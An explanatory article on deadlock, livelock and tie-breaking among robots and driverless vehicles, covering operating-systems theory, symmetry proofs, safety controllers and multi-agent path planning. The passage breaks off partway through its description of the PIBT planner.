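# Deadlocks and standoffs among autonomous vehicles and robots

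## What deadlock, livelock and gridlock mean for machines that share space

Robots and driverless vehicles that share a floor or a road sometimes block one another so that none can proceed, although each is working as designed. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed robotaxis (driverless taxis) from three makers, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, facing off in the street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports the scene, for which the bystanders' video is the only evidence. Journalists call such a scene a standoff, a deadlock or gridlock, often interchangeably, but the terms describe different problems with different remedies. Engineers borrowed deadlock, the most precise of the three, from the theory of operating systems, the software that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among running programs.

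### The four conditions for deadlock

Suppose one program is waiting for a disk controlled by a second program, which is itself waiting for the first to finish updating a file that both use. Neither can proceed, however long they wait. *System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, gives this example and lists four conditions that must all hold for programs to deadlock. It also notes that deadlock is a logical problem that can arise wherever tasks compete for resources. It illustrates this with cars queued around the four sides of a square, where the resource they compete for is the space each car occupies.

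| Condition | For programs | On a floor or road |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Each program has sole use of the resources it holds | Two vehicles cannot stand in the same space |
| Hold and wait | A program keeps what it has while it waits for more | A vehicle stays in its space until the next one is free |
| No pre-emption | Nothing takes a resource away before the program has finished with it | Nobody lifts or tows a vehicle out of the way |
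| Circular wait | The programs form a closed chain, each waiting for something the next one holds | The vehicles form a closed chain, each waiting for space the next one holds |

Deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer can rule it out by making sure that one of them never holds. Mutual exclusion must stay on the road, because two vehicles in one space is a collision. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) therefore prevents circular wait instead. In its design, vehicles ask one another for permission to cross an intersection, and when two have requests pending at the same time, the one with the newer request withdraws it and grants the other's. The paper gives the waiting time this takes. A designer can also prevent hold and wait by letting a vehicle enter only when its whole path through the intersection is free. Coffman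 and colleagues warned that the same policy in a computer leaves resources idle for long periods, and on a road it would leave much of an intersection empty while vehicles queue outside.

Warehouse designers often choose one-way aisles, where two robots can never meet head-on but can enter from one end only. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025), a dissertation on warehouse robots, treats these aisles as the standard example of deadlock prevention. It also describes two other strategies. One uses a signal to admit one robot at a time to a two-way aisle, and the other lets the deadlock happen, detects it and makes one robot reverse. Robots in one-way aisles can still deadlock if they form a ring around a block of shelving, all travelling in the permitted direction.

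### Four vehicles in one intersection

An intersection can be modeled as a square of four cells, each with room for one vehicle. In this example, traffic drives on the right, and four vehicles arrive together, one from each side. All are going straight, and each enters the first cell on its path.

- The northbound vehicle stands in the south-east cell and needs the north-east cell.
- The westbound vehicle stands in the north-east cell and needs the north-west cell.
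- The southbound vehicle stands in the north-west cell and needs the south-west cell.
- The eastbound vehicle stands in the south-west cell and needs the south-east cell.

Four vehicles at an intersection can deadlock so that none can move. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes this as a case that any intersection control scheme has to exclude.

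A wait-for graph has one dot per vehicle and an arrow from each vehicle to the one it waits for. Here the arrows form a closed loop, from northbound to westbound to southbound to eastbound and back to northbound. Coffman and colleagues reported that such a loop is necessary and sufficient for deadlock when every resource is one of a kind and the other three conditions hold. (Their graph joins resources rather than vehicles, but the two are equivalent when every vehicle holds a single cell.) Road space is always one of a kind, because a vehicle that needs the north-east cell cannot use a free cell elsewhere instead.

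Removing any one arrow frees all four vehicles. If the eastbound vehicle were turning right, for example, it would leave the south-west cell by the southern road and never need the south-east cell. The southbound vehicle could then drive out through the south-west cell, followed by the westbound vehicle through the north-west cell and finally the northbound vehicle. The eastbound vehicle could also free the others by backing out, if nothing stood behind it, and the deadlock would not have formed if it had waited at the line. The same principle applies to rings of any length. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry goods around factories and warehouses), shows that a ring of vehicles keeps moving as long as it has one free place and stops permanently when a vehicle takes the last one.

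With three vehicles in the cells and the fourth still at the line, everyone can get through. Computer scientists call such a state safe, meaning that some sequence of moves still lets every task finish. The state stops being safe when the fourth vehicle enters. Deadlock can also become unavoidable well before anything stops. If two vehicles enter a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, both keep rolling for a while, but they can't both get across unless one backs up. In *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets*, Oriolo and Russo Russo (2024) call a state like this "bound to deadlock", meaning that things may still be moving but every possible continuation ends in a stall.

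### Why floor space is harder to manage than memory

An operating system can break a deadlock in ways that aren't available on a road. It can abort one program and give its memory to the others, or suspend a program, save its state and restore it later. According to Coffman and colleagues, taking a processor away from a program is easy because the processor's contents are quick to copy, but taking a resource away is effectively ruled out when the program would lose its work.

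A vehicle takes up space even with the power off, so it can release one space only by moving into another that is free. Very often the only space it could move into is directly behind it, and another vehicle has already pulled up there. Backing out may then require every vehicle queued behind it to back out first.

In the classical theory, any item can leave a full store, but Lin and colleagues note that only the vehicle at the head of the queue can leave an aisle. A vehicle may therefore be stuck behind one whose route is blocked, even if its own onward route is clear.

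Deadlock is also harder to predict when each location has little room. Oriolo and Russo Russo consider items moving through a network on fixed routes and ask whether a given state is safe. If every point has room for at least two items, this can be checked quickly, because a state is safe unless some group of items has already stalled. If every point has room for only one, the problem is NP-hard even on a simple grid, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the network grows. Computer networks usually have ample buffers, but railways do not, and the paper cites a figure of about 11 per cent for the share of the US network that had double track in 2015. A warehouse cell or a narrow street with room for one vehicle resembles the railway. Only cramped layouts of this kind have states where nothing has stalled yet but deadlock is already unavoidable, and these layouts are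 where robots and robotaxis tend to get stuck.

### Livelock, gridlock and other jams

Two vehicles can deadlock even when the space between them is empty. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of driving software, describes one vehicle going straight and another turning left through the same point. Each detects the other and stops to let it pass, so the wait-for graph has just two arrows, one in each direction. Each vehicle stays stopped because of how it predicts the other will move.

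In a livelock, machines keep moving or reacting to one another but make no progress. An alarm that detects only stationary vehicles would miss it. Müller gives the example of two storage machines heading for the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and retreats, then both return and the sequence repeats. Robots can do the same on open floor. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a method for planning the motion of many robots, detects this by checking whether a robot's estimated distance to its goal alternately rises and falls. It then gives the planner a wider variety of movements until one robot steps sideways.

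Gridlock is a traffic jam in which queues block the exits that would drain them, in effect a deadlock spread over a road network or a floor. It can start when drivers enter an intersection on green with no room on the far side. When the light changes, they block the cross traffic, whose queue grows back to the previous intersection. If this happens all the way around a block, the queues form a closed loop. Lin and colleagues calculate that on a warehouse floor with room for two carts on each stretch of aisle, eight carts in the wrong places are enough to gridlock a block, even if the rest of the floor is empty. Street grids contain many such loops, so *Rules of the Road* (2020), a set of driving rules with mathematical proofs of safety and progress, can guarantee progress only when traffic is sparse.

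Ordinary congestion looks much like deadlock from the kerb. Vehicles queue because more of them want to use a road than it can carry, as on a motorway at rush hour, and the queue clears once demand falls. A closed ring of vehicles with fixed routes stays deadlocked however far demand falls.

Starvation holds up one machine while the others do well. For example, a vehicle in a side street waits for a gap in main-road traffic, but no gap comes. The textbook example is a group of philosophers around a table who each need two chopsticks to eat. They are deadlocked if each has picked up one chopstick and is waiting for another. Starvation, in Indiana University's account, means that at least one hungry philosopher never gets to eat. Total traffic figures can look excellent even while a vehicle is starved. The usual remedy is a rule for taking turns, and *Rules of the Road* gives priority to the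 vehicle that has waited longest.

Finally, in a common-cause halt, many machines stop at once because something they all depend on has failed. For example, every robot in a warehouse halts if the radio network that carries their orders fails. Each robot would stay stopped even if all the others were removed, whereas any vehicle in the four-cell intersection could then move.

Definitions of deadlock vary. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of how robots get past one another in tight spaces, reports a common usage in which robots are deadlocked when they settle into an undesirable equilibrium and stall, with no mention of a chain. *A-DRIVE* (2022), which deals with road vehicles, is closer to the operating-systems sense: each vehicle waits for another at a shared stretch of road, and to recover, they must break a tie or at least one must yield and back off. The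 narrower sense is more useful for explaining incidents because an engineer can see from a closed chain where to intervene. "Standoff" can keep its everyday meaning of a few vehicles facing each other with none giving way, whatever the reason.

### A test for miscoordination

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible aims choose actions that conflict. Whether a jam counts as miscoordination depends on the answers to three questions.

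1. Does each machine wait on another machine in the group?
2. Is the chain of waits closed?
3. Could the same machines, with no new abilities, have got through by choosing differently?

A jam counts as miscoordination only if the answer to the third question is yes. For a livelock, the wording is the same except that "reacts to" replaces "waits on".

Many striking pictures of stuck vehicles can be ruled out as deadlocks before the third question arises. In November 2026 a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos in a line behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, had only that video to go on, and wrote that the van had apparently parked in the lane and that a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. Each Waymo waited for the vehicle in front, but the van waited for none of them. The chain was therefore open, and driving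 the van away would have released every vehicle in it. In July, Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that Waymos had run out of charge in the city's holiday traffic. Those cars didn't form a circle either, because a car with a flat battery waits for a tow truck or a charger, and the cars behind wait for it.

Seeing vehicles stand still is not enough to establish that a chain is closed. Cheng and colleagues built an automatic detector that draws an arrow from one simulated car to another if the first has stopped and their predicted paths would have put them in the same place at the same time. They compared it with a simple timer that flags any car stuck for too long, and had people review the recordings. For a driving system called Roach, reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the detector's deadlocks and 46 per cent of the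 timer's. For another system, OpenCDA, they confirmed 40 and 20 per cent. Even with every car's position and speed on record, most of the alarms for OpenCDA were false. A half-minute bystander video of a real standoff provides far less information, so a judgement of deadlock based on one should be somewhat tentative.

Whether the vehicles could have avoided deadlock by choosing differently depends on the moment considered. Once the four vehicles are in their cells, it may be too late, particularly with traffic behind them. The fair moment to consider is the last safe state, when a different choice would still have let everyone through. At that point, any one of the four could have waited at the line. But if staff set robots down in a narrow aisle so that, from the start, no sequence of moves delivers them all, the robots will deadlock however well they choose, and the fault lies with the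 placement or the layout.

A jam can also result from one vehicle's error rather than from miscoordination. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, describes a Waymo that turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo. That turn was wrong whatever the other two cars did, and if the software had misread the lane, avoiding the error would have required a better ability to read lanes. Miscoordination is more puzzling because each vehicle's choice can be reasonable on its own, as when two cars each stop to let the other pass and neither moves.

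### Who makes the decisions

What "choosing differently" involves depends on who does the choosing, and there are three settings.

In many warehouses, one planner sets each robot's route and the order in which robots pass through each crossing, as in the systems Lin and colleagues study. The robots follow this plan and do not negotiate with one another. When they deadlock, the cause is either a bad plan or a good plan disrupted by an event it did not account for, such as a robot stopping to let a person by.

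A robotaxi company's vehicles usually run the same software, but each car senses its surroundings and decides for itself, and it may meet another car running the same program. The simulated cars in Cheng and colleagues' study work this way. Letting cars communicate does not guarantee that they will coordinate. OpenCDA allows communication, but the search still found more deadlocks with it than with Roach. Cheng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to OpenCDA's rigid rules and their sensitivity to the order in which cars decide.

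Vehicles from different makers share neither a planner nor software. A Chinese account of the three-way scene from October, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places it in Austin, Texas, and attributes it to each car deciding from its own sensors and algorithms, with no way to negotiate priority with another brand. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on the account of the person filming, and the video cannot show what any of the three cars was predicting about the other two.

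## Why identical machines following the same rule get stuck

Two vehicles that run the same software can be unable to settle which of them goes first. Suppose two identical delivery robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, at the same distance and speed. Each runs a deterministic program, one that always produces the same action from the same inputs. Because the robots have the same inputs, they either both stop or both move forward and meet. A rule such as "wait two seconds, then try again" doesn't help, because both robots try again at the same time.

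### The symmetry argument

The robots start as mirror images, meaning that reflecting the scene in the plane of the door swaps their positions, speeds and memory contents. Their sensors therefore receive mirror-image readings. If the program treats left and right alike, it turns those readings into mirror-image actions, which leave the robots as mirror images again. The same is true of every later step. Neither robot can go first, because they would no longer be mirror images if one were in the doorway while the other waited outside. Instead, they can collide, stand still, or keep backing away and returning (a livelock).

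Dana Angluin proved the first results of this kind in 1980. She showed that in a wide class of symmetric networks, computers with no names or numbers of their own cannot elect a leader, meaning exactly one computer in charge. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, applied the idea to the dining philosophers, where each pair of neighbours shares one chopstick. They proved that no program can guarantee that anyone eats if it is deterministic, is the same for every philosopher, starts everyone in the same state and uses no central coordinator.

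The proof holds even if the philosophers act one at a time, in order around the table. If the program has each of them reach first for the left chopstick, they all reach for different chopsticks and all find the same thing, so they end the round in identical states again. Neighbours share a chopstick, so the philosophers cannot all eat at once, and because their states match after every round, none of them ever eats.

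A doorway that admits one robot at a time poses an even simpler problem, mutual exclusion. According to *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem*, no deterministic solution can be symmetric, but symmetric solutions that use random draws exist for any number of programs.

The easiest way to avoid getting stuck is to make the machines different. Lehmann and Rabin ruled this out by assumption, noting that it would be easy to give the philosophers different programs if their starting values differed. Robots have serial numbers, and two robots that can exchange them can let the lower number go first. Two driverless cars that cannot communicate also have different serial numbers, but neither car's program receives the other's number. A difference helps only if both programs receive it and use it in the same way.

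### How a safety controller brings robots to a standstill

Robots can also stop one another without being identical. Many have one controller that drives them towards a goal and a second that overrides it to prevent collisions. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses what happens when the second controller uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that the controller must keep at or above zero. For two robots a distance D apart with a safety margin Dₛ, the measure is h = D² − Dₛ².

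At each moment, the goal controller computes a velocity that points straight at the goal and is proportional to the remaining distance. The safety controller then selects the closest velocity that does not let h fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer sets. When the robots are far apart, they can move at exactly the velocities their goal controllers compute. As they get closer, h shrinks and so does the speed at which they may approach each other.

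When two robots and their goals lie on a single line, each robot may have to get past the other. Both drive freely at first, until the constraint starts to slow one of them and, a little later, the other. From then on h decays exponentially towards zero, and the robots come to rest exactly one safety margin apart. Grover and colleagues describe this as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards the goal cancels the repulsion from the other robot. Both forces act along the line between the robots, so neither robot swerves.

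They proved that this happens however strongly each robot is drawn to its goal. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't prevent the deadlock, because the constraint cancels a strong pull as completely as a weak one. The relevant symmetry is in the robots' positions and goals, so two robots with quite different settings can still get stuck. An earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), studied robots that control their acceleration and defined deadlock in a way that a robot can check for itself: its velocity and its final command are both zero, but its goal controller is still commanding movement.

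Velocity-obstacle methods have a similar weakness. With these methods, a robot rules out every velocity that would cause a collision if the others kept their present course, then picks from the rest. In the original version, two robots can oscillate because both swerve, find the way clear and swerve back. Reciprocal velocity obstacles prevent this by having each robot make part of the correction. A widely used successor, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), replaces the forbidden velocities with straight-edged regions, so a robot can find its best permitted velocity very quickly. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) identifies the frequent deadlocks these regions cause as ORCA's major limitation.

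### When sensor noise breaks the tie

Real robots are never perfectly symmetrical. Their sensors are noisy, their wheels slip and one of them always arrives slightly earlier. Whether these small differences break the deadlock depends on how the controller responds to them.

When two robots meet head-on in the open, a slight tilt in the line between them gives the pull towards each goal a small sideways part. The safety constraint acts only along that line and does not cancel the sideways part, so the tilt grows and the robots slide around each other. Grover and colleagues found that the deadlocked arrangements of two robots form a set of measure zero, so an arrangement picked at random has no chance of being one of them. In their experiments, sensor noise kept them from aligning two real wheeled robots well enough to produce the deadlock, so they had to start the robots in a simulated deadlock.

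Three robots can deadlock even if they are not perfectly aligned. Suppose they meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each heading for a goal on the far side. Each robot is one safety margin away from the other two and may not move closer to either. The forces on a robot balance, and it stays still, if its goal lies anywhere in the 60-degree wedge between the directions of its two neighbours. An error of a few degrees leaves the goal inside the wedge, so the robot remains stuck. Grover and colleagues saw three real robots deadlock this way, and someone had to free them by hand.

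Control engineers call a resting state stable if the system returns to it after a small push. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) cites work by Tabuada and co-authors showing that barrier-function controllers can create unwanted stable resting states. Noise then has no lasting effect, because the controller corrects each disturbance. Walls can also stop noise from freeing the robots. Two robots that would have slid around each other in the open have no room to do so in a corridor one robot wide.

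Safety margins can also make machines ignore a difference that their sensors have measured correctly. For example, two cars might each yield unless they expect to reach the crossing point at least one second before the other. If one is 0.2 seconds ahead, both yield. The margin is sensible because neither car can predict arrival times to a fifth of a second, but it makes both cars yield whenever the expected gap is less than a second.

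Chandra and colleagues designed a controller that enlarges small differences in speed. Suppose two robots of length l are each a distance d from a doorway and moving at almost the same speed. For one to clear the doorway completely before the other arrives, it must travel d + l in the time the other travels d, so it must be about 1 + l/d times as fast. For robots half a metre long, this ratio is 1.25 at two metres from the doorway and 2 at half a metre, so breaking the tie early takes a much smaller change in speed. The controller aims for a ratio of 2 and makes the smallest adjustment that achieves it, speeding up the robot that is already slightly faster and slowing the other. Both robots stay on their paths.

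If the speeds are exactly equal, which Chandra and colleagues say is rare, neither adjustment is smaller and the system falls back on a central auction. A more likely problem is that the robots disagree about which is faster because the difference in speed is smaller than their measurement error. Both may then speed up or both slow down. If the errors vary from moment to moment, the robots may agree on the next reading, so the noise works as a crude random draw. They can go on disagreeing if the error is constant, as with a badly calibrated sensor.

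### Breaking a tie at random

Lehmann and Rabin's solution was to add randomness. Each hungry philosopher picks left or right with equal probability, waits for that chopstick and lifts it. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first one down and picks again at random. Deadlock then has probability zero, even if an adversary who has seen every past pick chooses who acts next. This guarantees progress only for the group, so one philosopher can still starve. The guarantee also depends on the circular table. Herescu and Palamidessi showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (2001) that the method fails for general layouts, and they proposed that the philosophers draw random priorities instead.

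Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and in every round each independently backs off with probability 1/2 and otherwise advances. The tie breaks when exactly one backs off. Either robot can be the one to do so, each with probability 1/4, so the tie has a 1/2 chance of breaking in each round and lasts two rounds on average. The chance that it lasts more than k rounds is (1/2)^k, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds.

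With n robots that each advance with probability p, the chance that exactly one advances is

np(1 − p)^(n−1).

If each of n robots advances with probability p, the chance that exactly one advances is np(1 − p)^(n−1). The derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np), which is zero at p = 1/n, so the best achievable chance is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). That is 0.50 for two robots, 0.44 for three, 0.42 for four and 0.39 for ten, and it tends to 1/e, about 0.37, as n grows. Even a large group therefore needs fewer than three rounds on average to pick one robot. Four vehicles at an intersection would need about 6.6 rounds on average to settle their whole order, if they adjust p each time one leaves.

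Choosing p well requires knowing how many robots are competing. If ten robots all used 1/2, the chance of success would fall to about 1 per cent per round, and they would need around a hundred rounds on average. The draws must also be independent. Computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic formula from a starting value called a seed, so two identical robots with the same seed would draw the same numbers and stay tied.

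Rounds also take longer on a road than in a computer. A vehicle has to move far enough for the other to notice, and in a quarter of rounds both vehicles advance and have to brake. If a round takes three seconds, ties between two cars last six seconds on average, but one in sixteen lasts more than twelve. These delays are acceptable in a warehouse aisle, but perhaps not on a road where impatient drivers are waiting.

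Randomly nudging a robot's velocity is less reliable than randomly deciding which robot goes first. Grover and colleagues point out that a small push sets deadlocked robots moving, but the controller that stopped them may then stop them again. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots detect the deadlock, circle each other at the safety distance until they have swapped places, and only then head for their goals. They proved that two robots using this method do not fall back into deadlock.

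### Doorways, corridors and crossings as tests

Robotics researchers test tie-breaking in doorways, hallways, intersections, blind corners and similar places where robots get in one another's way. They call these situations social mini-games. Under Chandra and colleagues' definition, a social mini-game exists when at least two robots would overlap for some minimum time whichever of their preferred paths they took. If one of them has an equally good path that avoids the other, the situation doesn't qualify. Most social mini-games involve two to four robots.

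The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* notes that ORCA and its variants can stall in head-on hallways and doorways unless something breaks the symmetry. It reports that one extension, ORCA-MAPF, raised the success rate from 15 to 99 per cent in some tests. When a robot's average speed drops below a threshold, it shares its state with its neighbours. They all build the same small grid map and run the same planner for multi-agent path finding (MAPF), which finds collision-free paths for several robots at once. Identical deterministic software helps here because the robots plan from one shared description of the scene instead of mirror-image views, so each computes the same plan and follows its own part of it.

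The survey also compares ORCA-MAPF with two other methods. IMPC-DR plans short trajectories and applies a fixed rule when it detects a coming deadlock, and CADRL is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). All three succeeded in every trial at a doorway, in a hallway and at an intersection, but they took different amounts of time. The table shows the average makespan ratio, which is based on when the last robot arrives. Lower is better.

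| Method | Doorway | Hallway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-MAPF | 1.43 | 2.07 | 1.39 |
| IMPC-DR | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| CADRL | 1.38 | 1.86 | 1.30 |

ORCA-MAPF's hallway figure has a standard deviation of 2.38, larger than the average, so some runs must have taken far longer than others. IMPC-DR kept closest to the ideal path in the doorway and hallway but changed speed a lot. CADRL hardly changed speed and took wide detours. The survey also gives flow rates through the doorway, in robots per second per metre of width: 1.13 for IMPC-DR, 0.08 for CADRL and 0.02 for ORCA-MAPF. These large differences are hard to reconcile with such similar makespan ratios, and they probably reflect how fast each method drives its simulated robots as well as how the robots coordinate.

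Learned policies can still get stuck, despite the perfect scores in these trials. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) tested a learned policy at a doorway 1.5 metres wide, with 100 trials per setting. With the policy alone, robots could stall in front of the doorway, each yielding to the other. Adding a deadlock detector and a local planner, much as in ORCA-MAPF, consistently raised the share of trials in which every robot reached its goal.

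### What each tie-break assumes and costs

| Tie-break | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Every robot has a different rank, and the others can learn it | Low-ranked robots may wait very long, even when letting them go first would be quicker |
| Keep right | Everyone keeps to the same side, and there is room for two to pass | Detours, and no help where only one robot fits |
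| Random draw | Draws are independent, and the robots know roughly how many are competing | Wasted rounds, and no upper limit on the wait |

Keeping right is deterministic and the same for every robot, yet it works in a wide corridor. The symmetry argument does not apply there because the rule treats left and right differently. Each robot moves to its own right, and they pass without either having to go first. At a doorway wide enough for only one, both robots move to their own right and still need the same gap. The symmetry argument applies again because a half-turn about the middle of the doorway swaps the two robots, and a keep-right program gives them actions that match under that half-turn. According to Chandra and colleagues, such rules perform better than random nudges and can come with formal guarantees, but many do not extend beyond three robots.

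Keeping right is also a convention, one of several equally good rules, and it works only if everyone follows it. Robots without a convention may keep changing sides. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, describe an earlier method that rewards robots for passing decisively but values left and right equally, which leads to unstable switching when robots meet symmetrically. Their own system learns which side to aim for and how much weight to give each encounter. All its robots share one trained network, so training can settle on a common side. Each robot also updates its choice on a randomly offset schedule. However, they had to train a separate network for each number of robots.

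Priority does not have to be permanent. "First come, first served" ranks robots by arrival and is easy to implement, but Chandra and colleagues warn of long waits when several vehicles arrive at once, which is when a tie-break matters most. Auctions can take urgency into account, but the robots need a way to exchange bids. *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) tested a central coordinator that assigns priority and makes the other robots wait outside the intersection. Across 500 simulated trials for each number of robots, more robots reached their goals than when each decided for itself, because the intersection stayed clear. Their average speed in dense traffic was lower because they spent much of the time standing still, and the benefit became erratic with nine or ten robots.

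## Planning paths for many robots at once

A central planner that sets the paths of all the robots in a warehouse is solving a problem called multi-agent path finding (MAPF). Central planning removes the guesswork that can stall two robots at a doorway, but it does not rule out deadlock. Finding the best plan for hundreds of robots takes too long, so practical planners use shortcuts, some of which leave robots blocking one another.

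### What a planner has to solve

Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out the usual definition. The input is a graph (a set of locations, with edges between neighbouring ones) and a start and a goal for each robot. On a warehouse floor, the locations are usually the cells of a grid. Time runs in equal steps, and at each step every robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. A solution gives every robot a path to its goal that obeys two rules:

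- Two robots never occupy the same cell at the same step.
- Two robots never swap cells in a single step, because they would have to pass through each other.

Most planners let a robot enter a cell in the same step that another robot leaves it. Many also let a closed ring of robots rotate, with each robot moving into the next one's cell at once. Under these rules, the four vehicles in the intersection described earlier are not deadlocked, because all four could move forward one cell together. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, caution that such a move may be hard to synchronise on real robots.

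Planners usually try to minimise either the makespan, which is the number of steps until the last robot arrives, or the sum of costs, which adds up every robot's arrival time.

It is easy to decide whether any solution exists. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis proved this in 1984 for numbered pebbles that slide one at a time into an empty neighbouring location, as in the 15-puzzle. Their method finds a solution whenever one exists. For n locations it needs at most on the order of n³ moves, and some cases need that many. Kornhauser's thesis, *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, The Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications* (1984), traces the problem to memory management in distributed computers. Robotics researchers overlooked the result for decades, according to *Non-optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)* (Röger and Helmert, 2012), partly because the published version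 was sketchy and the promised full version never appeared. *A Linear Time Algorithm for the Feasibility of Pebble Motion on Graphs* (Yu, 2013) shows how to decide whether a solution exists, without finding one, in time proportional to the number of locations and edges.

These results also apply to robots that move simultaneously. A line of robots that advances together could instead advance one at a time, starting from the front, so the only new moves are rotations, in which robots filling a cycle all move at once. Yu and Rus give efficient tests for that case in *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations*.

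This is consistent with Oriolo and Russo Russo's finding that it is NP-hard to tell whether a cramped network is heading for deadlock, because their items follow fixed routes, whereas a MAPF planner chooses the routes. Okumura and colleagues note that finding any solution is NP-hard on graphs with one-way edges, such as those representing one-way aisles, although some well-connected one-way layouts are easy.

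Finding the best solution is hard even with two-way aisles. Goldreich proved it NP-hard for pebbles in 1984, in *Finding the Shortest Move-Sequence in the Graph-Generalized 15-Puzzle is NP-Hard*. According to Okumura and colleagues, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a makespan within any factor smaller than 4/3 of the best. Simple search fails because there are too many combinations of moves. A robot on an open grid has five options at each step, so 100 robots have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, joint moves before collisions are ruled out.

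### Planning one robot at a time

Prioritised planning avoids these combinations by ranking the robots. The planner finds the best path for the top-ranked robot as if it were alone, then the best path for the second that avoids the first, and so on. Each search involves only one robot, so the method is fast, but it can miss solutions.

Suppose three cells form a corridor A–B–C, with a side bay D off the middle cell B. Robot 1 starts at A and must reach C, and robot 2 starts at C and must reach A. If the planner plans robot 1 first, it sends robot 1 straight through B at step 1 to C at step 2. Robot 2 cannot enter B at step 1 because robot 1 is there. If robot 2 waits at C, it must leave when robot 1 arrives at step 2, but its only exit is B, and the two robots are not allowed to swap cells. Robot 2 therefore has no path. The layout is symmetrical, so planning robot 2 first leaves robot 1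 with no path either.

A planner that considers both robots together can solve the problem in four steps by sending robot 1 into the bay.

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C |
| 1 | B | C |
| 2 | D | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | C | A |

The swap takes at least four steps because one robot has to detour through D. It would take six if a robot could not enter a cell at the same step as another left it. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) uses a similar pair of robots to explain that the planner fails because it usually does not revise a path once it has fixed it. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, built a planner that searches through possible rankings. A better ranking often helps, but in the corridor both rankings fail.

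*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) identifies two ways a higher-ranked robot can leave a lower-ranked one without a path. The higher-ranked robot can park at its goal and block the way, or drive through the place where the lower-ranked robot is waiting. To prevent both, the paper changes the planner and puts a condition on the layout.

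The revised planner makes every robot keep clear of the start positions of all lower-ranked robots. The condition, which later papers call "well-formed", is that any two endpoints (the places where robots start and finish) must be connected by a path that doesn't touch any other endpoint. Each endpoint may also serve only one robot in a given planning problem. For round robots of radius r, the robot's centre must stay at least r from the walls and at least 2r from the other endpoints along the path.

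With both in place, planning cannot fail, because a robot can always wait at its start until every higher-ranked robot has parked, then follow a path that avoids their parking places. No higher-ranked robot will drive through its start while it waits. In practice the planner looks for a quicker plan, with this one as a fallback. The corridor does not meet the condition because each robot's goal is the other's start.

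Ordinary prioritised planning has no such guarantee and can fail even on a well-formed layout, because its top-ranked robots ignore where the others are waiting. The revised planner's paths tend to be slightly longer, and it fails on some problems that the ordinary one solves, such as two robots travelling the same way down a narrow corridor when the one behind ranks higher. On maps of real buildings, Čáp and colleagues found that the revised planner reliably solved many problems on which both ordinary prioritised planning and ORCA failed.

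Road networks are often well-formed, since a driver can usually reach one parking space without crossing another. Warehouse designers can do the same by keeping the places where robots stop out of the aisles, but the extra access lanes take up floor space. Okumura and colleagues note that the condition is hard to meet when robots are densely packed.

### Pushing robots out of the way

PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), which Okumura and colleagues introduced, doesn't need a well-formed layout. It plans a single step for every robot, then plans again once the robots have carried out that step. A robot's priority rises by one at every step until it reaches its goal, then drops back to a starting value below one. The starting values all differ, which breaks ties between otherwise identical robots.

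1. The planner takes the robots in order of priority, highest first, skipping any that already have a move.
2. It ranks the robot's own cell and the neighbouring cells by their distance from the robot's goal, and reserves the closest one that no other robot has reserved.
3. If a robot without a move is standing in that cell, that robot inherits the first one's priority and the planner deals with it immediately. It may not stay put or swap places with the robot that is pushing it.
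4. If the pushed robot finds a cell, both moves stand. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the planner backtracks and tries the first robot's next choice.

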